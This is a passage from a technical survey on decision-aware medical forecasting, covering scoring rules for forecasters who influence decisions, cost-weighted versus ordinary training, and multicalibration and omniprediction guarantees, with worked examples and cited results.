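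This leads the user to make some bad decisions. Giving B to 10 of every 100 patients results in five fewer successes. Giving it to only one in 100 reduces the loss to half a success, but multiplies B's score by 100, so a single unexpected success for B changes the payment from −0.81 to −81. Chen and colleagues prove that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. They also doubt that users would keep their promise. A manager who has learned which job candidate is better would sometimes have to hire the worse one, which they call "simply not credible".

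A doctor who believes the forecast is in the same position, with more at stake. The scorer also needs to know the exact probability that the doctor would choose each treatment, but doctors don't choose treatments with known probabilities.

Doctors randomise patients in trials when they don't yet know which treatment is better. The forecast doesn't influence who gets which treatment in a trial, so the ordinary Brier score is enough to reward honest forecasts for both treatments. A hospital could therefore score competing models on trial patients before anyone acts on the forecasts. Forecasters would still have an incentive to steer decisions once the trial is over and the hospital starts scoring forecasts used in live decisions.

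### Paying the forecaster in the user's utility

A forecaster who receives a fixed share of the user's utility prefers the same outcomes as the user. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of a 1% share is 0.006 when the user takes A and 0.001 when the user takes B, so the forecaster recommends A. The user can always follow the recommendation and never has to choose at random.

A fixed share doesn't reward the forecaster for saying how good A is. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, add that by selling shares at a rising price. In a simple version, a forecaster who states an expected utility of m receives m shares for a total price of m²/2, and so earns

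m · u − m²/2

where u is the utility the user obtains. With A, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18 on average, while exaggerating to 0.8 earns 0.16. The best the forecaster can do with B is 0.005. When the outcome is simply success or failure, this payment is half of a bonus of 1 for success minus the usual Brier penalty. The bonus breaks the symmetry that made the lie profitable.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that such a payment can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what that action's expected utility is. Suppose recovery is worth 1, permanent disability 0.5 and death 0. A treatment with chances of 45%, 10% and 45% for these outcomes has an expected utility of 0.5, and so does one with chances of 10%, 80% and 10%. The payment gives the forecaster no incentive to report which of the two it is, but a patient who considers permanent disability worse than death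 needs to know. The scheme therefore gives up the main advantage of reporting probabilities, which is that users can apply their own utilities to them.

Consulting several forecasters adds restrictions. None of them may profit when the treatment fails, and in general the user has to pay even those whose information turns out to be useless.

The practical obstacle in medicine is measuring utility. The former intensive care patients, whose minimum acceptable chance of survival ranged from 1% to 90%, would each need a different payment rule. Hudson adds that an outcome can change the user's utility function or their ability to report it honestly. A patient left with brain damage may be unable to say what the result was worth to them.

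Boeken and colleagues get around the limit on what a forecaster will reveal by assuming more. They pay the utility plus a small bonus for accuracy,

U + Δ · S

where U is the utility obtained and S is a proper score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The scorer must know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The bonus is then too small to make a worse action attractive, but it still rewards a full and honest forecast for the action taken. In the example the gap is 0.5, so Δ could be 0.4. If S is 1 minus the Brier penalty, honesty earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.904, and steering the user to B earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.464. With a weight of 10 instead of 0.4, steering would win.

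They suggest that a user might know such a gap for a risky operation. But doctors often want a forecast because two treatments seem close. In that case the safe bonus is tiny, so the forecaster has little reason to work on accuracy.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and still lets the user take the best action, but has the user consult at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is their own score minus the average score of the others. An easy-to-predict action raises everyone's score equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the user towards it.

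Suppose the user has two forecasters and believes the higher report for each action. If one reports A as 0.05 and the other tells the truth, the user still takes A, and the liar expects to lose 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30 to the rival. If both understate A, the user takes B and both earn zero. Either could then gain 0.30 by telling the truth about A, so this outcome isn't stable. Hudson proves that every stable outcome leads the user to the best action with an honest forecast for it, and that no symmetric score can achieve this without being zero-sum. If there are exactly two forecasters, the user can also average the reports instead of believing the higher one.

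The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. Suppose instead that the second forecaster wrongly believes B succeeds 55% of the time, and the user averages the reports. The first forecaster knows the true probability for B, but can gain from that knowledge only if the user takes B. If the first forecaster reports A as 4%, the average for A falls to 32%, just below B's 32.5%, and the user chooses B. The first forecaster then expects to win 0.45² ≈ 0.20, while the user ends up with the worse action.

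This is normal in medicine, because vendors train their models on different hospitals' records. A hospital would also have to find two good models for the same decision and run both on every patient.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training models to account for how their forecasts affected the user's choice. Without competition, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. With competition, the user's utility kept rising. Because the competitors were versions of the same model, the test shows little about rivals with different data.

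### Scoring against observed frequencies

Boeken and colleagues have a second proposal, which removes the reward for predictability directly. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier penalty is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the action, which the forecaster can reduce only by steering the decision. The divergence-based score penalises only the first part.

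The scorer doesn't know p, but can estimate the error from a group of cases. If a share q of n patients recover, the estimate is (q − f)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1), where the subtraction corrects for chance variation in q. If 64 of 100 patients recover, a forecast of 60% scores −0.0007, which is practically no error, and a forecast of 40% scores 0.055. The estimate is right on average as long as each action taken has at least two patients.

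In the original example, telling the truth leads to A and lying leads to B, but both have an expected error of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying and doesn't gain by being honest either. Honesty becomes strictly better only if the user takes every action at least sometimes. Unlike the reweighted score, this score doesn't require anyone to know how often the user takes each one.

This scheme's score doesn't correct for confounding, although the scheme may look the most realistic because hospitals often give similar patients different treatments. In the earlier example, doctors treated only the patients who weren't frail. A forecaster who correctly says that 40% would die if everyone had the treatment gets a penalty of 0.04, while one who says 20% gets none, even though the 20% figure would mislead a doctor deciding whether to treat everyone.

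Detailed models are also harder to score because two cases rarely get the same forecast. The UK's liver score, for example, uses 22 characteristics of patient and donor. The scorer would have to group cases that are only roughly alike, and some of the differences within a group would count as forecasting error.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

All five schemes assume the forecaster cares only about the pay. But a surgeon who advises on surgery may earn more by operating, and a company may sell both the model and the treatment. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating forecasters for decisions that go against their interests, so that they have no reason to prevent those decisions. The right compensation depends on how much each decision is worth to the forecaster, which a surgeon or a company has reason to exaggerate. As Chen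 and colleagues point out, Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event the forecaster predicts. This assumption is more reasonable for a diagnosis than for the result of a treatment.

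## Whether to train the model on the user's costs

Sometimes a hospital can tell the builder exactly how it weighs errors. The builder can put those costs into the loss function that trains the model, or train the model as usual and apply the costs to its finished predictions. In most experiments, training on the costs brings little benefit or does harm. The main exception is a model too simple to fit the true risks everywhere.

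### Two ways to use the same costs

At the hospital with the 6% cut-off for ovarian surgery, operating on a cancer does 16 times as much good as operating on a benign tumour does harm.

The builder can leave the costs until after training and train the model with a standard loss such as the logarithmic loss. This is −log p when the tumour is malignant and −log(1 − p) when it is benign, where p is the model's output. The loss is proper, so its expected value is lowest when p equals the true probability of cancer, q. The hospital then applies its 6% cut-off to the predictions.

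To train on the costs, the builder multiplies the loss for every malignant tumour by a weight w, here 16. The expected loss is then

−w · q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

and the output that minimises it is

p = w · q / (w · q + 1 − q)

This output is no longer a probability of cancer. A woman with a true risk of 10% gets an output of 1.6/(1.6 + 0.9) = 64%. The hospital now operates when the output is at least 50%, which corresponds to the same true risk of about 6%. If both models learned the true risks perfectly, they would lead to the same operations.

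Anyone who knows the weight can undo the distortion with

q = (p/w) / (p/w + 1 − p)

For the woman with an output of 64%, this gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 10%. Someone who doesn't know the weight can make serious mistakes. If the hospital with the 20% cut-off treated the outputs as true risks, it would operate on every woman with a true risk above 1.5%. To apply its own costs correctly, it would have to raise its cut-off to an output of 80%.

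Some builders copy the malignant cases or drop some of the benign ones instead of using weights, which distorts the outputs in the same way. They often do this because the disease is rare, without meaning to judge how bad each kind of error is.

### Experiments with X-rays and photographs

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two procedures on images. For the medical test, they used a 121-layer neural network and 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. They also trained a vision transformer, a different kind of network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. In each test they chose one class, such as pneumonia, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other.

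They trained each model five times with the weights and five times without them. They then converted the ordinary predictions with the weighting formula, so that they could judge both sets by the same weighted loss. They also measured utility by counting correct classifications, again with a weight of 99 to 1. These are the averages over five runs:

| Class with the extra weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Utility, costs in training | Utility, costs applied afterwards |
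|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ordinary training with later adjustment had the lower weighted loss in every row, even though the other models had trained on that loss. The loss was 7% lower for pneumonia and 27% lower for cats. In every test except lung infiltration, the worst of the five ordinary runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. Ordinary training also did better when the weights were chosen to compensate for the rarity of diseases instead of being fixed at 99 to 1.

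The later adjustment is essential. For pneumonia, ordinary predictions without it did much worse on the weighted loss than the model trained with weights.

The user benefits less than one would expect from the loss figures. Utility rose by 6% for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or lung infiltration, because a better probability often leads to the same classification. These models all chose between many classes. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied pneumonia alone, with a yes-or-no outcome, and found a statistically significant but small difference. Vanderschueren and colleagues, whom Autor and colleagues cite, concluded from a 2022 comparison that including the costs matters more than whether they enter during training or afterwards. So for the yes-or-no decisions of most medical models, these experiments are better evidence that weighted training is unnecessary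 than that it does much harm.

### Why weighting can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks. The model must learn from the image how likely each disease is, and then use what it has learned to choose an output. Weighting the loss gives the model the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn. An incentive here is the amount by which the loss falls when the model improves, since training adjusts the model to lower the loss.

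Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 40% risk of pneumonia, but finer details in their X-rays would separate 100 patients with a 20% risk from 100 with a 60% risk. Learning those details lowers the ordinary logarithmic loss by 13%. If the loss instead weights pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other cases, the model's best output is 98.5% for all 200 patients before it learns the details, and 96.1% for the lower-risk group and 99.3% for the higher-risk group afterwards. Learning the details lowers this weighted loss by only 7%.

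But the comparison reverses at very low risks. If the details separate patients with a 0.5% risk from patients with a 1.5% risk, learning them lowers the weighted loss by 5% and the ordinary loss by only 2.4%. A weight of 99 implies that a user choosing whether to treat will treat patients whose risk is above 1%, so this distinction, unlike the earlier one, changes who gets treated. Whether weighting helps or hurts therefore depends on the patients' risks and on which distinctions are hard to learn. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could give better incentives in some settings, such as when early learning is very easy.

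Random noise may also explain part of the result. Only about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 190 X-rays, showed pneumonia. With a weight of 99 each, they made up nearly a quarter of the total weight, so their chance features could strongly influence the model. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are generally more precise, but reject it because ordinary predictions did worse than weighted ones before adjustment. That comparison doesn't rule out noise, because unadjusted ordinary predictions are on the wrong scale for the weighted loss regardless of how much the model has learned.

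### When the model is too simple

The case for training on costs is stronger when the model can't represent the true risks. Logistic regression, the most common method for medical risk scores, computes a weighted sum of the patient's features and converts it into a probability. With two features, patients with the same predicted risk lie on a straight line, and the lines for different risks are parallel.

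In *Tailored Bayes*, Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues (2021) simulated data that break this pattern. In one simulation, the true risk is x₂/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two features between 0 and 1. The risk is 50% along the line x₂ = x₁ and 30% along the line x₂ = (3/7)x₁, which has a shallower slope. An ordinary logistic regression gets the 50% line about right, but it gets the 30% line wrong because its risk lines are all parallel. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because it only selects another parallel line. A user with a 30% cut-off would do better with a model that gets the 30% line right, even if it gets the 50% line wrong.

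Tailored Bayes fits the model mainly to patients near the user's cut-off t. It first estimates each patient's risk r with an ordinary model. It then refits the model, giving each patient the weight

exp(−λ · (r − t)²)

The builder chooses λ by testing several values on held-out data, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. With t at 15% and λ at 10, a patient with an estimated risk of 20% gets a weight of 0.98, and one with an estimated risk of 65% gets 0.08. Unlike the weights for pneumonia, these don't depend on whether the patient had the outcome, so they aren't designed to inflate the predicted risks.

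Karapanagiotis and colleagues tested the method on deaths within ten years of a breast cancer diagnosis, using 4,718 patients for training and 3,810 others for testing. Doctors in Cambridge discuss chemotherapy when it would improve ten-year survival by 3 to 5 percentage points, and recommend it when the improvement would be larger. If chemotherapy lowers the risk of death by 22%, patients would gain 3 points if their risk without it is about 14%, and 5 points if their risk is about 23%. The tailored model did better than an ordinary one at most cut-offs, including those in this range. The largest gain, at a cut-off of 15%, was equivalent to finding 3.6 more patients per 1,000 who would die without treatment, with no increase in unnecessary treatment. The tailored model gave more weight than the ordinary one to the number of lymph nodes with cancer.

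A second test used records of 9,031 British heart surgery patients. Guidelines recommend replacing a heart valve through a catheter instead of by open surgery when the predicted risk of death from surgery is above 10% or 20%, depending on the guideline. The tailored model beat both an ordinary model and EuroSCORE, the standard risk score, at the 10% cut-off, but at 20% it beat only EuroSCORE.

These gains are modest and come from comparisons with logistic regression. A more flexible model might have estimated the risks well enough to make tailoring unnecessary. But in one set of simulations, Tailored Bayes matched or outperformed a flexible method based on decision trees when 10% or 30% of patients had the outcome.

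### Training for net benefit

A builder can go further and train the model directly on a measure of decision quality. Net benefit, the usual measure in medicine, counts true positives and subtracts false positives, with the false positives weighted according to the user's cut-off. In *Net benefit as an objective function during development of machine learning algorithms*, Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that training for net benefit would sometimes lead to better decisions than training on an unweighted loss. They offered some preliminary evidence and called for research on when this holds.

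In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) tested training a model on net benefit. Net benefit is hard to train on because it changes only when a prediction crosses the cut-off. A small change to the model usually changes no decisions, so it doesn't show how to improve the model. They started from a model with ordinary training, replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve, and gradually made the curve steeper.

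Their first test used 3,781 people from the Framingham heart study, 630 of whom developed coronary heart disease within 15 years. Training for net benefit brought no clear improvement at cut-offs of 5%, 10% or 20%. They then used 44 public datasets, most of them with two cut-offs. After removing the cases where nearly any model or no model would help, they had 59 combinations of dataset and cut-off. The table gives the average net benefit as a share of the highest possible value:

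| Type of model | Ordinary training | Trained for net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 |
| Generalised additive model, which can fit curves | 0.5921 | 0.5625 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 |

Only logistic regression improved, and the 95% interval for its gain, from −0.0001 to 0.0193, just includes zero. For an outcome that affects 20% of people, the gain is equivalent to about two more true positives per 1,000. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost with ordinary training would add the equivalent of about 22 per 1,000.

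Logistic regression tended to gain more on datasets where XGBoost outperformed it by more. This fits the idea that training for the decision helps when a model is too simple for the data. But the average gain disappeared when the researchers trained on much smaller samples. Tailored Bayes had shown gains in simulations with as few as 500 cases, so the two methods may differ in how much data they need.

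For the two simpler types of model, Gorgels and colleagues used settings chosen for ordinary training, which may have disadvantaged the new objective. They doubt that this explains the results, because XGBoost did not improve even with settings chosen for net benefit. They also had no large collection of medical datasets. Their results are still evidence against training for net benefit as a general replacement for ordinary training, and suggest that a builder whose logistic regression fits poorly should try a more flexible model before changing the objective.

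### Larger decisions

Many decisions involve more than treating or not treating one patient. A hospital may have to assign staff to wards or plan routes, where one choice limits the others. Decision-focused learning trains a predictive model on the cost of the plan that results from its predictions. If c is the list of true costs and ĉ the prediction, the loss is

cost of the plan chosen using ĉ − cost of the best plan for c

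with both plans valued at the true costs c.

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a number x. The best choice switches at about x = 1. A straight line fitted to the costs in the usual way predicts them fairly well but places the switch at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong route for every value in between. Another line predicts the costs much less accurately overall but places the switch correctly.

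Knowing the user's costs can also help a builder decide which data to collect. In Liu's example, more observations near x = 1 would improve the choice of route, while observations above x = 4 would mostly improve predictions that don't affect that choice. A builder could use the costs this way and still train with an ordinary loss.

If the route's cost did follow a straight line, the usual method would find that line with enough data, and training on the decision would have no advantage. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves a stronger result for a broad class of problems. When the model can represent the truth and data are plentiful, estimating first and optimising afterwards leads to smaller losses than training on the decision. Liu explains that a decision contains less information than the data. Two quite different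 costs can lead to the same route, so training on the route discards information about the costs.

No real model is exactly right, so a builder needs to know how wrong a model can be before training on the decision becomes better than estimating first. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on the decision is better when the model is wrong enough, but estimating first can still be better at avoiding large losses when the model is nearly right. The paper's measure of how wrong the model is depends on the true distribution, which the builder doesn't know, so in practice the builder has to compare both methods on new data.

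Another reason to estimate first is that it takes less computation. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (2021) notes that training on the decision requires solving the planning problem again at each step, and recommends estimating first wherever that doesn't lead to worse decisions. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey that shares its title with Liu's tutorial, adds that small changes in a prediction usually leave the best plan unchanged, so builders have to train with approximations. Training on net benefit requires approximations for the same reason.

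Sometimes decisions go wrong because the model predicts too little about the outcome, not because of how it was trained. Suppose a hospital will need either 10 or 30 units of blood next week, with equal probability, and a missing unit is nine times as bad as a wasted one. A model that predicts only average demand gives 20. If each wasted unit counts as 1, stocking 20 units has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50, while stocking 30 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 20 = 10. Training on the hospital's costs would push the prediction up to 30. Predicting the probability of each level of demand would lead to the same order, and the same probabilities would also serve a hospital that worries more about waste.

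### When the costs change or a second user arrives

A model trained in the ordinary way needs only a new cut-off when the user's costs change. When American panels disagreed about the cut-off for statins, doctors could apply either one to the same predicted risk. A builder who had tailored a model to one cut-off would have had to refit and retest it for the other. Karapanagiotis and colleagues recommend fitting the model for a range of plausible cut-offs when users' preferences are uncertain. This gives the same patient several predicted risks, each meant for a different decision.

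The formula for undoing class weights avoids refitting the model but can't add distinctions the model didn't learn. If confusing patients at 20% risk with patients at 60% risk added little to the training loss under the old weights, a new user with a 40% cut-off will get poor predictions even after the correction.

With more than two outcomes, undoing the costs may be impossible. Autor and colleagues show that under some utility functions, different sets of probabilities produce identical outputs. If the first hospital treats two types of cancer in the same way and values the results equally, a model trained on its utilities isn't rewarded for distinguishing them. A second hospital with a separate treatment for each type can't recover the distinction from the model's output.

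One compromise is to train for many cut-offs at once. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes scoring systems with small whole-number points that people can add up by hand. Each was trained to maximize average net benefit at ten cut-offs from 0 to 90%. On eight public datasets, their net benefit did not differ significantly from that of standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression. They used fewer features than logistic regression, which may be a good reason to choose them. But the builder must still decide how much each cut-off counts in the average, and equal weights suit few medical users, whose cut-offs are often below 20%.

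Ordinary training, with each user applying their own cut-off, is therefore the better default, especially when several users share a model or their costs may change. Training on the costs is worth trying when one user has a stable cut-off and needs a simple model, such as a score doctors can calculate at the bedside. To check whether it is likely to help, a builder can fit a flexible model to the same data. If the flexible model leads to clearly better decisions near the cut-off, the simple one is probably missing something there, and tailoring it to the costs may recover part of the difference. The builder should then compare the tailored and ordinary versions on new patients, and keep the ordinary version for anyone with different costs.

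## Predictors with guarantees for many possible utility functions

Training a model in the ordinary way and letting each user choose their own cut-off is a good default, but it doesn't guarantee that every user will be well served, even if the model is calibrated. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of an outcome and the other half have a 50% risk. A model that predicts 30% for everyone is calibrated, because 30% of the patients do have the outcome.

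Suppose a false positive has a loss of t and a false negative has a loss of 1 − t, which gives a cut-off of t. A user with a cut-off of 0.2 treats everyone, for an average loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 per patient. A user with a cut-off of 0.4 treats no one, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If both users treated only the second group, their average losses would be 0.09 and 0.13, respectively. Neither user can treat only that group by changing the cut-off, because the model gives both groups the same prediction.

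Computer scientists have defined several guarantees that a builder can offer without knowing users' costs. They differ mainly in what they compare the user's results with:

| Guarantee | What it promises | Does the 30% model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | No user would do better by acting on one fixed forecast for everybody | Yes |
| No swap regret for any user | No user would do better by replacing one recommended action with another throughout | Yes |
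| Decision calibration | No user in a stated family would do better by acting on the predictions as another user would, and each can calculate their average loss in advance | Yes |
| Multicalibration | The predictions are calibrated within each of many groups | No, if the two groups are among them |
| Omniprediction | No user would do much better with any rule from a stated class | No, if the class includes treating only the second group |

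### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed decision calibration for models with many possible outcomes, such as the skin-disease model that one company offers to many clinics. With seven diagnoses and every probability rounded to the nearest 10%, such a model could give 8,008 different predictions. Full calibration requires each prediction to match the observed frequencies, so the company would need enough patients who received each one.

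A clinic that either treats or doesn't treat only divides its patients into two sets. Decision calibration requires the predictions to be right on average within each set, for every division that some user might make. Formally, let ℓ be any loss in a stated family, and let δ be any rule for turning predictions into actions that would be best for some loss in the family. The model is decision calibrated if

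E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p))]

where y is the real outcome and ŷ is an imaginary one drawn at random from the prediction p. The user can calculate the left side before any outcomes are known. This is useful to a hospital that can't follow up all its patients.

To correct a model, the builder searches for the division with the largest mismatch, shifts the predictions in each set by their average error, and repeats. If users have K actions and the tolerance is ε, this takes a number of rounds at most proportional to K/ε². The data needed grows polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, rather than exponentially as with full calibration.

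Zhao and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions, using 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds were enough to bring the losses that users would expect much closer to the losses they would actually have, but the actual losses fell only slightly.

Decision calibration can't help the two users described at the start. The user with the 0.2 cut-off expects to lose 0.14 and does, so there is no error to correct.

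### Finding and correcting miscalibrated groups

Multicalibration would detect the problem, because it requires calibration within groups as well as overall. Researchers introduced it in 2018 to protect minorities from unfair predictions. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, restate it as a condition on covariance. Take all the patients with the same prediction, and let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The condition is

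|Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α

for every group in a chosen class, where α is a small tolerance. An approximate version requires this only on average over the predictions. In the 30% model, a quarter of all patients are in the second group and have the outcome, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10. If group membership told the builder nothing more about the outcome, it would be zero.

A builder can learn a multicalibrated model by repeatedly finding and correcting a group whose predictions are wrong on average. Here is an example with four equally large groups of patients:

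| Patients | True risk | Starting prediction | After correcting for diabetes | After correcting for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no diabetes | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Older, no diabetes | 30% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Younger, diabetes | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Older, diabetes | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Every patient starts with a prediction of 30%. The builder finds that 40% of the patients with diabetes have the outcome, so the builder raises their predictions by 10 points and lowers everyone else's by 10. The builder then checks the patients at each prediction separately. Among those now at 20%, the outcome occurs in 30% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones. Among those at 40%, the figures are 50% and 30%. The builder corrects the predictions to match these rates. No group defined by age or diabetes is then miscalibrated at any prediction, so the loop stops.

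The loop must end. Correcting an average error of d in a share m of the patients lowers the mean squared error by m · d², which is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 for each of the two diabetes corrections. This error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so if every correction lowers it by at least 0.0001, there are at most 10,000 corrections.

The hard part is finding the groups with errors, because 22 yes-or-no characteristics have more than four million combinations. The builder uses a learning algorithm for this search, and *Omnipredictors* shows that the algorithm can be quite weak. For example, if some rule in the class classifies 70% of cases correctly, the algorithm may only need to find one that is right 51% of the time. The builder also needs enough data, because chance patterns can easily look like real errors in a search over many groups.

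### Why one predictor can serve losses it never saw

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor is also good for users whom nobody considered during training. They call a predictor f an omnipredictor for a family of losses L and a comparison class C if, for every loss ℓ in L, there is a function k such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ

where the minimum is over all the rules c in C. The function k is the post-processing, which depends on the user's loss but not on the data. For a choice between treating and not treating, it is simply the user's cut-off. The inequality means that each user loses at most δ more than with the best rule in C for their own costs. The 30% model loses 0.05 more than the rule of treating only the second group, for both users, so its δ is at least 0.05 if C contains that rule.

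If a predictor is multicalibrated for C with tolerance α, then δ is at most 2αB for the losses in this example, where B is the larger of the two error costs. For the user with the 0.2 cut-off, B is 0.8, so if α is 0.01, that user's loss is at most 0.016 above that of the best rule.

This holds because, among patients with a prediction of 20%, multicalibration makes treatment under any rule in C almost uncorrelated with the outcome. The rule therefore does about as well as treating the same share of these patients at random. If the loss is convex, as it is with fixed penalties for false positives and false negatives, a random mixture of actions can't beat the best single action for all of them. When 20% of them have the outcome, that action is the one the user chooses by taking the prediction at face value.

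The argument works for any convex loss that doesn't change too sharply with the action. A hospital can therefore use the same predictor after a new treatment changes its costs, as long as the treatment doesn't change the outcome being predicted.

Omniprediction also addresses the problem that Tailored Bayes was designed for. When the true risk was x₂/(x₁ + x₂), a logistic regression could fit the line for one cut-off but not the lines for all of them. *Omnipredictors* uses nearly the same example and reports that a single omnipredictor built from the two features comes close to the lowest possible loss for any fixed costs of false positives and false negatives. The omnipredictor can do this because it doesn't have to be linear, even if the rules it is compared with are.

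*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter explanation. In an imaginary world where outcomes occur with exactly the predicted probabilities, acting on the predictions is the best policy. If replacing the imaginary outcomes with real ones changes neither the user's average loss nor any competing rule's by more than ε, then the user's average loss in the real world is at most 2ε higher than the best competing rule's.

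This approach also leads to a method called calibrated multiaccuracy, which takes less computation. The predictions must be calibrated overall and right on average in each group, but the builder doesn't have to check each group separately at every prediction. If the comparison class contains only yes-or-no rules, these conditions are enough for any bounded loss, convex or not. The algorithm alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating, and each step lowers the squared error.

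### What a user gains by trusting the forecast

Many users have no alternative rule in mind and only want to know whether they can take a forecast at face value. Swap regret measures what they could lose by doing so. It is the most a user could gain by replacing each recommended action with another one throughout:

max E[u(σ(a), y) − u(a, y)]

Here a is the action that looks best given the forecast, and the maximum is over all replacement rules σ, such as "whenever the forecast leads me to treat, don't treat".

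Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for half the patients when their true risk is 20%, and correctly predicts 10% for the other half. With the same costs as before, a user with a cut-off of 0.3 treats the first half, for a loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12. Leaving them untreated would lose 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the swap regret is 0.05. The regret rises to almost 0.10 for a cut-off just below 0.4, and it is zero for a cut-off of 0.15 or 0.5, because the error doesn't change what those users should do.

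Hu and Wu's measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest swap regret any user could have when utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. If it is low, no consistent reinterpretation of the forecast would have helped any user much, whatever their utility function. If g is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, the measure lies between g² and 2g. In the example, g is 0.10, so some user could lose at least 0.01 and none could lose more than 0.20.

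U-calibration gives a weaker guarantee. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the user's loss from following the forecasts minus the loss from using the best single forecast for every case. In the long run, a user who follows U-calibrated forecasts does about as well as someone who knew only the overall rate of the outcome.

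The earlier umbrella example shows the difference. The forecasts were 40% and 60% on days when the true chance of rain was 20% and 80%. If the two kinds of day are equally common, it rains on half of all days. Someone with a 30% cut-off carries an umbrella every day, as they would with a fixed forecast of 50%. No user does worse than with that fixed forecast, so the forecasts satisfy U-calibration. But their calibration decision loss is at least 0.04, because g is 0.20.

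### How fast forecasters can keep these promises

Much of the theory concerns a forecaster who makes T predictions in a row and learns each outcome before making the next one. The outcomes can follow any pattern, including one chosen to make the forecaster fail. The table shows how the total regret or error grows with T, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors except where the logarithm is the main term:

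| Guarantee | Growth with T |
|---|---|
| U-calibration | √T for every bounded loss, and log T for smooth losses such as the Brier score |
| Low swap regret for every user, with a yes-or-no outcome | √T |
| Omniprediction | √T |
| Multicalibration | T^(2/3) |
| Ordinary calibration error | At least T^0.544, and at most slightly less than T^(2/3) |

For T = 10,000 forecasts, √T is 100, or 0.01 per forecast, and T^(2/3) is about 464, or 0.05 per forecast. The two rates for U-calibration come from Frongillo and colleagues, whose algorithm achieves both at once. Earlier algorithms had a regret of √T even on the Brier score. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) credits the swap regret result to Hu and Wu, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the last two rows.

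*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) proves the √T rate for omniprediction. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this is the best possible rate for a forecaster who serves only one user and knows that user's loss. A forecaster can therefore serve every user at nearly the same rate as one user, even though no forecaster can achieve ordinary calibration at that rate.

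The same paper reduces the data needed to train an omnipredictor from a fixed set of records. The calibrated multiaccuracy method of 2023 needed data in proportion to 1/ε¹⁰ to bring the error down to ε, so halving the error took 1,024 times as many patients. The new method needs data in proportion to about 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many, the same as for a single known loss. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that part of the saving comes from requiring only omniprediction, which is a weaker condition than calibrated multiaccuracy and needs less data.

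Okoroafor and colleagues' predictor is randomised, so two patients with identical records could get different risk estimates, which would be hard to defend in a hospital. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) gives a predictor that isn't randomised and needs about as much data. The paper also achieves the best possible rate for multicalibration, 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many patients.

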